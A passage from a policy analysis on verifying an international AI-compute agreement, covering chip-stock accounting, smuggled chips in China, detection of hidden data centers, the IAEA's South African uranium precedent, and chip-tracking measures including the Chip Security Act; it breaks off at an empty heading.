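Because the formula squares each error, the largest one dominates the total. Suppose the verifier has traced 18.6 million H100e with an error of 2 percent, or 0.37 million, and the errors in the inspected and destroyed chips are negligible. If the production error is 5 percent, or 1.01 million, the combined error is 1.08 million, and better tracing would barely reduce it. If the makers' records cut the production error to 1 percent, the combined error would fall to 0.42 million, and most of it would come from tracing.

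Epoch AI calculates most owners' holdings as shares of its estimated total, so the public figures are not independent. If the total is 5 percent too high, most of the holdings are too, and the 4.5 million chips left over would be wrong by only about 225,000. If an inspector counted the seven companies' 15.7 million chips directly, that figure would not change with the estimated total, and the whole error of 1 million would fall on the remainder. The public remainder therefore looks more stable than an audited one would be, at least until the auditors also had good production records.

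### Where the smuggled chips are in the account

The 4.5 million could include the smuggled chips under China or under "other owners", or it could leave them out. The table shows the effect of each possibility, using Epoch AI's median of 660,000.

| Where the smuggled chips are | In China, million H100e | Other lawful owners | Total without a named company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the China figure | 1.12 | 3.36 | 4.48 |
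| Inside "other owners" | 1.78 | 2.70 | 4.48 |
| Outside both | 1.78 | 3.36 | 5.14 |

The first reading doesn't fit the evidence. It would leave 460,000 H100e for everything China bought legally or made itself, but Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's official sales and Huawei's 2025 output already add up to 930,000. Epoch AI also defines its main China category as purchases through official channels.

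The third reading would require chips that never appeared in the makers' sales. Chips stolen from a factory could fit, but the large known cases began with an ordinary sale to a company outside China. Nvidia recorded the revenue, so the chips are already in the 20.2 million, and adding them would count them twice.

In its ownership methodology, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia did not wrongly credit diverted chips to CoreWeave, xAI or the largest cloud companies. If neither those companies nor China's official buyers account for the smuggled chips, they have to be subtracted from "other owners". Epoch AI can now display them as a separate group, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for China and other owners already add up to about 4.5 million, which leaves no room for a third group.

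At the median, about a fifth of the "other" category is in China. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, almost half would be, leaving 1.76 million for all the smaller cloud companies, national projects, universities and firms like Tesla. That looks low, though public data can't rule it out.

If the verifier accepted a front company's invoices for 50,000 chips that are now in Shenzhen and subtracted those chips as traced, the remainder would be 50,000 too small.

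Smuggling adds more uncertainty to estimates of China's stock than domestic production does. The 90 percent range for smuggling is 1.3 million H100e wide, while ChinaTalk's range for domestic output is a little over 500,000 wide. American negotiators trying to estimate China's stock would therefore gain most from better smuggling data, even though better production data would do more to narrow the estimate of the world total.

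### Low, middle and high cases

Nobody has carried out the inspections, so the remainder can only be forecast. The three cases below add up the chips that a verifier would probably fail to find in a census of the stock at the end of 2025. The percentages are assumptions. Figures are in thousands of H100e.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven named companies (15.7 million) | 79 (0.5% missing) | 157 (1%) | 314 (2%) |
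| China's official holdings (1.12 million) | 56 (5%) | 224 (20%) | 448 (40%) |
| Other lawful owners (3.36 million minus smuggled chips) | 154 (5%) | 540 (20%) | 704 (40%) |
| Smuggled chips | 145 (half of 290) | 495 (three quarters of 660) | 1,440 (90% of 1,600) |
| Dead chips with no acceptable proof | 101 (0.5% of the stock) | 202 (1%) | 404 (2%) |
| **Remainder** | **535** | **1,618** | **3,310** |

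The middle case uses the coverage from the earlier census example, 99 percent for the named companies and 80 percent for other lawful owners, but assumes that smugglers' customers are much harder to find. The figures for dead chips are based on roughly one year of failures at 0.5 to 2 percent, because more than half of the computing power was sold in 2025 and the average chip, weighted by computing power, was therefore about a year old.

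The remainder is therefore about 0.5 million H100e in the low case, 1.6 million in the middle case and 3.3 million in the high case, or roughly 3, 8 and 16 percent of the stock. The low case assumes that everything goes well at once, and the high case assumes that everything goes badly. Such combinations are somewhat plausible, because a Chinese government that refused to cooperate would raise both the second and fourth rows.

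Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million falls between the low and middle cases. The middle case is higher partly because it includes 359,000 H100e of dead chips and chips missing from the seven named companies, which their figure excludes.

Smuggled chips make up less than a third of the middle remainder. Finding half of them would reduce the remainder by about 250,000 chips, and so would raising coverage of other lawful owners from 80 to 90 percent. Raising coverage is probably easier, since most of those owners have no reason to hide.

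All three cases assume the production total is correct. With the 5 percent production error from the earlier example, two standard deviations come to about 2.2 million, so a verifier who calculated a remainder of 1.6 million could not be confident that any chips were missing. If production were known to within 1 percent, two standard deviations would be about 0.85 million, and the middle remainder would be significant but the low one would not.

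### What a remainder or a zero can mean

A significant remainder shows that the records don't match the chips, but not why. Bankrupt owners, vague recycling certificates and warranty replacements could all produce one, so a government accused of hiding 200,000 chips could be honest and still unable to account for them.

Investigators can learn more from the pattern of missing chips than from their number. If 200,000 chips are missing from thousands of owners, roughly in proportion to how many each one bought, poor records are the likely cause. If all 200,000 are the same model, arrived in the same six months and passed through three distributors, investigators have good reason to suspect diversion.

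The remainder can also be negative, meaning that the verifier has found more chips than the makers reported. The IAEA records this as a "gain". For chips, the likely causes would be an underestimate of production, duplicate entries or copied serial numbers. A verifier should investigate a negative remainder as carefully as a positive one, because undeclared production could cause it.

The remainder can also be zero when a country is hiding chips. Suppose records show that a country should have 5 million chips. It presents 4.7 million to inspectors, hides 300,000 and produces forged old certificates saying that a recycler shredded 300,000. The account balances because the certificates cover the hidden chips. If the records had instead underestimated production by 300,000, the account would balance without any forgery.

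If a country's first census of old chips leaves none unexplained, that should arouse some suspicion. Honest companies lose paperwork, so a country whose thousands of owners can explain every chip since 2022 may have adjusted its reported losses to fit. After the census, a party that regularly updates its register should be able to explain every chip that enters or leaves. A shortfall of 50 chips in one update might be a clerical mistake, but the same shortfall in eight consecutive updates would total 400 chips and make an innocent explanation less likely. The IAEA tracks cumulative material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods for this kind of reason.

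### South Africa's enriched uranium

Nuclear inspectors had to draw up an opening balance for South Africa after it had already made and dismantled its bombs. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement that September. Four days later, the IAEA's General Conference passed a resolution calling for inspectors to verify that South Africa's declared inventory was complete, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recount in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*.

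An inventory is correct if everything on the list exists as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors had traditionally concentrated on correctness. The inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that experience in Iraq and North Korea had convinced the agency that "correctness is not good enough".

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons. Before it signed the agreement, it took them apart and melted the uranium into ingots. It then presented the ingots, hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, as part of its opening inventory. Inspectors could weigh and test the ingots, but that could not show whether the enrichment plant had produced more enriched uranium.

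They therefore reconstructed what the plant could have made. Enrichment separates uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted waste. It doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts must balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. If inspectors know how much natural uranium went in and how much uranium-235 is in the waste, they can calculate how much should be in the product and compare that with the declaration.

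The waste is the weak point of this method, because there is so much of it and operators have little commercial reason to measure it precisely. If a plant has 250 tonnes of depleted uranium and the measured concentration of uranium-235 is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the error is 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

The IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* (1992) found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but the agency's calculations for the enrichment plants left an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235. Inspectors went back to the pilot plant's operating records and to the waste. In 1993, the agency concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

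Between the two reports, on March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk publicly disclosed the weapons program. South Africa had already declared its uranium to inspectors while concealing what the uranium had been for. Similarly, a complete list of a country's H100s would not show which models it had trained on them.

A verifier could reconstruct chip production in much the same way. Processor wafers correspond to natural uranium, finished chips to enriched uranium, and rejected dies to waste. The rejects would again be the weak point, since slightly understating the yield could conceal tens of thousands of good dies. Chip inspectors would have some advantages, including serial numbers and the ability to compare records from suppliers in several countries. But finished chips belong to thousands of private owners, while South Africa's enriched uranium was controlled by one government that had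 decided to cooperate.

Even so, the reconstruction took about two years. The agency needed much longer to conclude more broadly that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA first included South Africa among the countries with that status in its annual report for 2010. A verifier could check many entries in a chip register soon after the draft agreement's 120-day deadline, but South Africa's experience suggests that judging whether the register was complete would take years.

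## What the missing chips could do and whether they could be found

While inspectors spend years judging whether a register is complete, the parties have to decide how much to worry about the missing chips. That depends on how many of the chips someone could use in one training run and whether inspectors would notice.

### Training time with every chip in one place

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which they call realistic but optimistic. The time for a training run is then:

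seconds = operations in the run ÷ (10¹⁵ × H100e in the cluster)

| Chips working together, H100e | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 300 | 39 days | 1 year | 11 years | 106 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
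| 660,000 | 25 minutes | 4 hours | 42 hours | 18 days |

The last row is Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed, rather than the 50 percent used in the table. Using 40 percent would make every time in the table a quarter longer, so the 18 days would become 22.

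Whether these times are alarming depends on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that specify a limit: 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in the other two. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e would take 12 days to exceed the strictest limit and 32 years to exceed the loosest.

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ operations, which is lower than its main limit. Sixteen H100s could pass this lower limit in about ten weeks, so it is much easier to break with a few chips than the main one, especially since anyone can already download many such models.

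An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for registering clusters that roughly follows these training times. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A cluster of just over 1,000 H100e would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so its deadline would come about two days before it could finish. A cluster of 9,000 would have the same deadline but could finish in a day and a half. The two years allowed for the smallest clusters also conflict with the draft's main text, which gives every covered cluster 120 days.

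### Chips scattered among many owners

The smuggled chips may be scattered among many owners. If each held 300 H100e, there would be 2,200 owners. Each could reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴ operations, in a 39-day run, so scattering the chips would hardly reduce the danger under that limit. Reaching the loosest limit, 10²⁷ operations, would take each owner 106 years, so no single owner would matter unless somebody brought many of the lots together.

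An organizer could buy up the lots of missing chips, but would have to find the owners and move their servers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that one training run could instead use many small sites, but would generally become less efficient as the number of sites grew.

Even in a single hall, a mix of chip types would take longer than the table suggests. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so if they all have equal shares of the work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, so 1,000 H100s and 1,000 H20s splitting a job evenly would finish it no faster than 300 H100s. Engineers could give the H20s less work, but the combined cluster would still equal only 1,150 H100e.

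A large cluster also needs fast switches and cables to connect its servers. Someone who bought two servers from a dealer probably never bought that equipment. A verifier could look for large purchases of it as well as for chips.

Hardware faults would be frequent. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 660,000 H100s would be interrupted every four and a half minutes. Operators can save their progress often and keep spare servers ready, but chips held in reserve don't contribute to training.

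Electricity may be the largest obstacle. Parshall estimates that an H100 in use draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and about 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. At that rate, 660,000 of them would need more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer air-cooled servers would need about a third less for the same computing power. Either way, the site would be among its country's largest electricity users, so the 18 days is best read as a limit on what the smuggled chips could do together.

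### The largest hidden cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten use the unaccounted remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but that cluster could be much smaller. The middle forecast of 1.6 million H100e could consist of one secret site with 100,000 and record-keeping errors for the rest, or of 5,000 small companies with 320 each.

Detection provides another bound. If R is the remainder and D is the size above which inspectors would be sure to find a site, then:

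largest hidden cluster ≤ the smaller of R and D

Suppose D is 100,000 H100e. Better records would then lower this bound only if they cut the remainder below 100,000, or 0.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. Cutting the remainder from 1.6 million to 500,000 would leave the bound unchanged, but it would reduce the number of sites of that size that could exist from sixteen to five.

A verifier that mainly fears one big secret project may therefore gain more from better detection than from tracing the last few percent of chips. Detection will help much less against many small projects, because inspectors are likely to miss small sites.

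### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten compare methods of detection at several sizes. The table sets their conclusions beside those of Scher and colleagues.

| Site, H100e | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site and its power supply | Detectable | Easy to find |
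| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | Mostly detectable | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | Much harder | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Not detectable from the air or from space | Difficult, especially below this size |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner hides a site, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests that a state with enough chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each.

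A hidden cluster at the top of that range could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in less than four months. A cluster at the bottom would need three years for that run, but only four months for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

The 10-megawatt threshold rests partly on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that the program can't find small data centers, since a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

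Evidence about cooling gives the line some independent support. A site with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or similarly large equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers would look odd.

The number of chips needed to reach the 10-megawatt line is less exact. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per H100e, which gives 10,000 H100e, but at Parshall's 1.6 kilowatts, about 6,000 H100s would be enough. Newer chips allow a cluster to have more computing power before it reaches the line, because computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. That trend will make future clusters harder to find, but it does not help someone hiding old chips, because their electricity use does not fall.

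Inspectors who find a data center would still have to learn what its servers are for, which an image of the roof doesn't show. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Inspectors could visit all of those, but visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts would be much harder, and public lists would be little help in choosing among them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers, partly because companies tend to publicize only their largest systems. A site is therefore usually missing from public lists for an innocent reason.

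Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods such as whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends imagery as one method among several.

### Electricity records and random visits

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100 H100e would go unnoticed among the millions of businesses that use similar amounts of power. Parshall is more optimistic about finding such sites, because training hardware runs day and night while most businesses close. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had average use above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month.

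Sixteen H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, and utilities have already found smaller loads than that. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave their names to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 cannabis sites were stealing electricity there at the peak, at 20 to 40 kilowatts each. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

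The disagreement is partly about who is searching. Parshall assumes investigators can trust the utility's data, which is reasonable when a government is searching for private hoards on its own territory. A foreign verifier searching for a government's secret site would have to rely on records that government could alter. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

Some hidden sites would be on premises that already use a lot of electricity, where meter readings alone would not be enough to find them. Parshall therefore calculates how many random visits it would take to find at least one. By the same rule as for sampling chips, if k of N possible places hide a site and k is large, about 3N / k visits give a 95 percent chance of finding one.

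Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each, and that about 235,000 places in the United States could hold such a site. The formula gives roughly 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, which raises Parshall's figure to about 24,000 visits a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

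These numbers are encouraging for catching one organized project, because finding one site gives investigators a lead to the others. They are much less encouraging for an inventory, because if 2,200 unrelated owners each have a few hundred chips, investigators who find one owner learn almost nothing about the rest. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never miss chips at a site they visit, which is optimistic for a large factory or warehouse.

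Hidden projects also need staff. Parshall expects about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so technicians at a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would make around 1,250 repairs a year. Any of them might report it, as might the electricians and builders who set it up. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that a scattered operation could stay secret. MIRI is also behind the draft agreement, which is a reason for some caution about its conclusion. The conclusion is more convincing for companies, which can't easily silence their former employees, than for a military project.

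### What a deal to destroy chips would leave behind

Hidden chips have a different effect on an agreement under which each country destroys part of its stock. Let d be the share of declared chips that a country destroys and u the share of its stock that escapes the count. The share that survives is:

surviving share = (1 − d)(1 − u) + u

The first term is the declared chips that the country may keep, and the second is the uncounted chips. The country exceeds the intended 1 − d by a fraction of u × d / (1 − d), which grows quickly as the cuts get deeper.

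| Share to destroy | Intended to survive | Survives if 1% is uncounted | If 5% is uncounted | If 20% is uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |

One critic of such a deal added the hidden 5 percent to the permitted 10 percent and got 15 percent instead of 14.5. The shortcut makes little difference for a 90 percent cut, but for a 50 percent cut it gives 55 percent instead of 52.5, which doubles the excess over the permitted 50 percent.

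If a census misses a different share of each side's chips, the deal also changes the balance between them. In the middle forecast, the census misses 1 percent of the computing power of the seven named American companies and about 40 percent of China's, including smuggled chips. Before any cuts, the seven companies have 15.7 million H100e and China has 1.78 million, a ratio of nearly nine to one. If each side destroyed 90 percent of what the census found, the companies would keep about 1.7 million and China about 800,000, a ratio of roughly two to one.

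That comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because private owners hold many of the missing chips and Beijing may not know where they are. American negotiators would probably notice the problem anyway. They could instead demand that China destroy 90 percent of its estimated stock. That would be 1.6 million H100e, but the census in this example would have found less than 1.1 million, so an honest Chinese government might be unable to comply.

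### How the importance of old chips changes

Sales figures support the argument that new chips soon outnumber old ones. The table follows a fixed hidden stock of 660,000 H100e, assuming the world adds 25 million H100e in 2026 and additions then keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The last column applies the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite.

| End of year | World stock, million H100e | Hidden share | Hidden stock's worth with 2025 methods, million H100e |
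|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 3.3% | 0.7 |
| 2026 | 45 | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| 2027 | 108 | 0.6% | 5.9 |
| 2028 | 264 | 0.25% | 17.8 |

By the end of 2028, the hidden chips would make up only 0.25% of the world's stock. But with the better methods available by then, they could do almost as much as the entire 2025 stock could with 2025 methods. Only a country whose main fear is falling behind would be reassured that everyone else would have the better methods too.

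Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Better training methods also make undetected sites more dangerous. Satellites may always spot a 10-megawatt site and struggle with a smaller one, but the smaller site will become capable of more over time. In 116 days, 10,000 H100e can perform 10²⁶ operations. If methods improve at the historical rate for three years, the same run would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten call the training limit at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". As limits fall to keep up with better methods, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before controls on new chips or declared facilities do.

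An agreement that capped chip production and restricted research would slow both trends. Parshall assumes that algorithms would then improve by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3. This is a guess, since no government has tried to restrict such research. The hidden share would shrink more slowly, and after three years the hidden chips could do 3.4 times as much as at the start, instead of 27 times.

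Slower progress would also give a hidden project more time. A training run can last so long that a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, finishes first. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At the current factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, T is about four and a half months. With yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent under an agreement, T is about two years.

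Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. Finishing the same run in four and a half months would take around 108,000. An agreement could therefore bring the largest runs within reach of a much smaller hidden cluster, well within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out, although inspectors would have two years to find it.

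Hidden chips will also wear out, but probably too slowly to solve the problem. If 0.5 to 2 percent fail permanently each year, at least 90 percent will still work after five years. A shortage of spare parts could put chips out of use much faster. If hardware failed at IBM's rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, each failure disabled one chip, and the owner couldn't repair any of them, only 54 to 78 percent of the chips would still be running after a year.

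If algorithms improve threefold a year, the stock becomes more useful even at the lower survival rate, since 0.54 × 3 is about 1.6. If they improve by 50 percent a year, it becomes more useful only if more than two thirds of it survives each year, which means losing less than about 3.3 percent a month. That threshold is in the middle of IBM's range. Under an agreement that restricted research, a hidden stock could therefore become more or less dangerous with age, depending largely on whether its owner could get repairs. An owner in China probably could, because independent shops there already fix hundreds of banned chips each month.

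## Records and incentives that would shrink the gap before a deal

Governments could start reducing the number of chips unaccounted for before they reach an agreement, because much of the gap comes from lost paperwork and from owners who have reasons not to disclose their chips. A measure helps if it gets unrecorded chips traced or traced chips inspected. It also has to cover chips that makers have already sold, which several popular proposals do poorly.

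| Measure | End states it helps with | Best change in verdict | Does it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to keep old records | Declared sale, recycling, loss | Keeps traced chips from becoming unrecorded | Yes, where the records survive |
| Ownership registry | Declared sale, decommissioning | Unrecorded to traced | Yes, if current owners have to register |
| Timed location checks | Declared sale, diversion | Unrecorded to traced | Only if the owner installs the software |
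| Amnesty | Diversion, smuggling | Unrecorded to inspected | Yes |
| Buy-back | Smuggling, decommissioning, loss | Unrecorded to inspected | Yes |
| Rewards for informants | Diversion, smuggling | Unrecorded to inspected | Yes, but mainly at larger sites |

### Keeping the records that exist

US export rules have generally required companies to keep their export records for five years. An exporter that sold A100s in 2021 could lawfully discard the last of that year's files at the end of 2026. Records of the first H100 exports will be five years old in late 2027. A recycler may never have been required to keep a list of processors.

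A government could order companies to keep their chip records. The most useful are server builders' files that match chips to servers, chipmakers' lists of returned and replaced chips, and any recyclers' lists that include processor serial numbers. The government could also require liquidators to deposit a bankrupt company's serial numbers before selling its servers.

Storing these records would cost almost nothing. At a kilobyte per chip, records for all 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 would fit on a phone. Companies would object more to the legal risk, because records kept for a future verifier could also help a prosecutor or a competitor's lawyer.

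A retention order would have a modest but fairly certain benefit. The middle forecast of the remainder includes 202,000 H100e of dead chips without acceptable proof. If the order saved good records for half of them, the remainder would fall by about 100,000 H100e. The order could not recover records already deleted, so it loses value every month that governments wait.

### Registries that owners would want to join

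A registry goes further by recording each chip's current owner and every later transfer. Owners of chips already sold would have to register them, and officials would compare these entries with the makers' sales lists.

Honest owners need a reason to register their chips. Governments could require a registry entry before a maker honors a warranty, a lender accepts chips as collateral or a marketplace lists them for sale. Registered chips would then be worth more than unregistered ones, much as a car sells for more with its title papers. This would mostly lead small cloud companies, universities and other lawful owners to register. It would do little about smuggled chips in China, whose holders already manage without warranties.

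Owners may not want rivals or foreign governments to know how many chips they have. An owner could keep its inventory private but register a cryptographic hash of it today. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work backward from the code to the file, but changing a single serial number in the file changes the code. When an agreement begins, the owner would reveal the inventory, and the verifier could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it in the meantime.

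Owners should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, or a rival could guess the contents and check each guess against the hash. The registry should accept only one hash per owner for each date, so that an owner can't register several inventories and later reveal the most convenient one. Even then, a hash proves only that the inventory existed when the hash was registered, and the inventory could still leave out a building.

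### Timing a chip's reply

Timing a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, called a landmark, can keep a registry entry up to date. The landmark first sends a random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The delay then limits the chip's distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

A verifier who doesn't know the chip's processing time can set it to zero, which loosens the limit but keeps it valid. The earlier limit of 1,000 kilometers for a 10-millisecond reply is based on the speed of a signal in fiber. A cheat might use radio links, which are faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 kilometers. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, that still rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away.

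A cheat can add delay but can't remove it, so a distant chip can't pass for a near one. But chips often look farther away than they are because their network is slow. A 30-millisecond reply in the same example would be consistent with southern China even if the chip had never left Malaysia. The test is harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark in about a millisecond to prove that it was still in Vietnam. The check also only locates the secret key, so someone who extracted the key could leave a small device in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

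The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favors a central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the system would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

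Two of CSET's recommendations would particularly help an inventory. The first is to make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, so that the duty doesn't pass to a buyer who might never have heard of it. The second is to have an independent operator run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET wants BIS, the US export-control agency, to certify that operator, but China would be unlikely to trust a company that answers to BIS. An international agreement would need an operator that both sides accept.

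CSET ranks timed checks above mail-in inspections, which makes sense for export enforcement because enforcers have to repeat the checks for years. For a one-time census, mailing in a chip has the advantage of counting as an inspection, while a timed check supports only a trace.

### Why old chips may not answer

A server from 2023 can't reply to a landmark until somebody installs software for it. The technology is fairly mature. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its TPUs across its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites working prototypes on H100s. Models older than the H100 may lack the secure key needed to sign a reply.

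Large cloud companies could install an update across their fleets within weeks, but a smuggler's customers would refuse it, and nobody can push it to a server that is cut off from the internet. Nvidia could offer new drivers and repairs only to owners who installed the update, but owners who refused could keep running the old software, and shops in Shenzhen would repair their chips.

Knowing which chips don't respond still helps investigators narrow their search. If a maker sold 10,000 chips to one buyer and 9,500 respond, inspectors have 500 to ask about instead of 10,000, though many of the 500 will be broken, switched off or in a secure facility.

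### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate would also have to pass the bill and the president sign it.

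The tracking requirements correspond to the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Representative Bill Huizenga's version from June, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how the system would work, although negotiators may have changed the wording since. It covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. Ordinary central processors, network switch chips and gaming chips are outside it. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods and vary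 them by region and by company:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another body that the department considers reliable
- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

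For an inventory, an audit could be far more useful than a company's statement, which only adds another document. An audit could count as an inspection if the auditor identified the chips and the other party accepted the result. However, Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived. This is a practical concern because a contractor allegedly staged dummy servers before a Super Micro review.

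The bill's deadlines are long. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on which methods work, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. Improved methods might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

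The June version is also looser than the committee's. The March text would have made companies tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the final rule "may" include that requirement. The department could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they hurt American competitiveness too much.

### What the Act would do for old chips

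The requirement to secure a chip applies when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover an H100 that reached a Malaysian data center in 2024 unless the chip later changed hands or left the country, for example if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company in 2028. The June version exempts all chips in the United States, so it would give Chinese inspectors nothing to check against an American declaration.

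A less prominent clause would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip, in effect creating a registry of American chips abroad. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help verify a later treaty. Making it compulsory is probably the most valuable change Congress could make for an inventory, since a list of holders would remain useful even if the timed checks work less well than hoped.

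The clause is ambiguous about old chips. It lets the department verify chips that have "been exported", which could include those sold years ago. But the department's power to demand information for the record covers companies involved with chips "being exported", and an owner's lawyers could argue that this excludes a 2023 sale.

Another part of the defense bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. A ban would also affect the inventory, because a lawful sale leaves a record of the importer's name and the chip's serial number, while a Blackwell smuggled into China leaves no accurate record of either.

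### The industry's objection and Nvidia's private view

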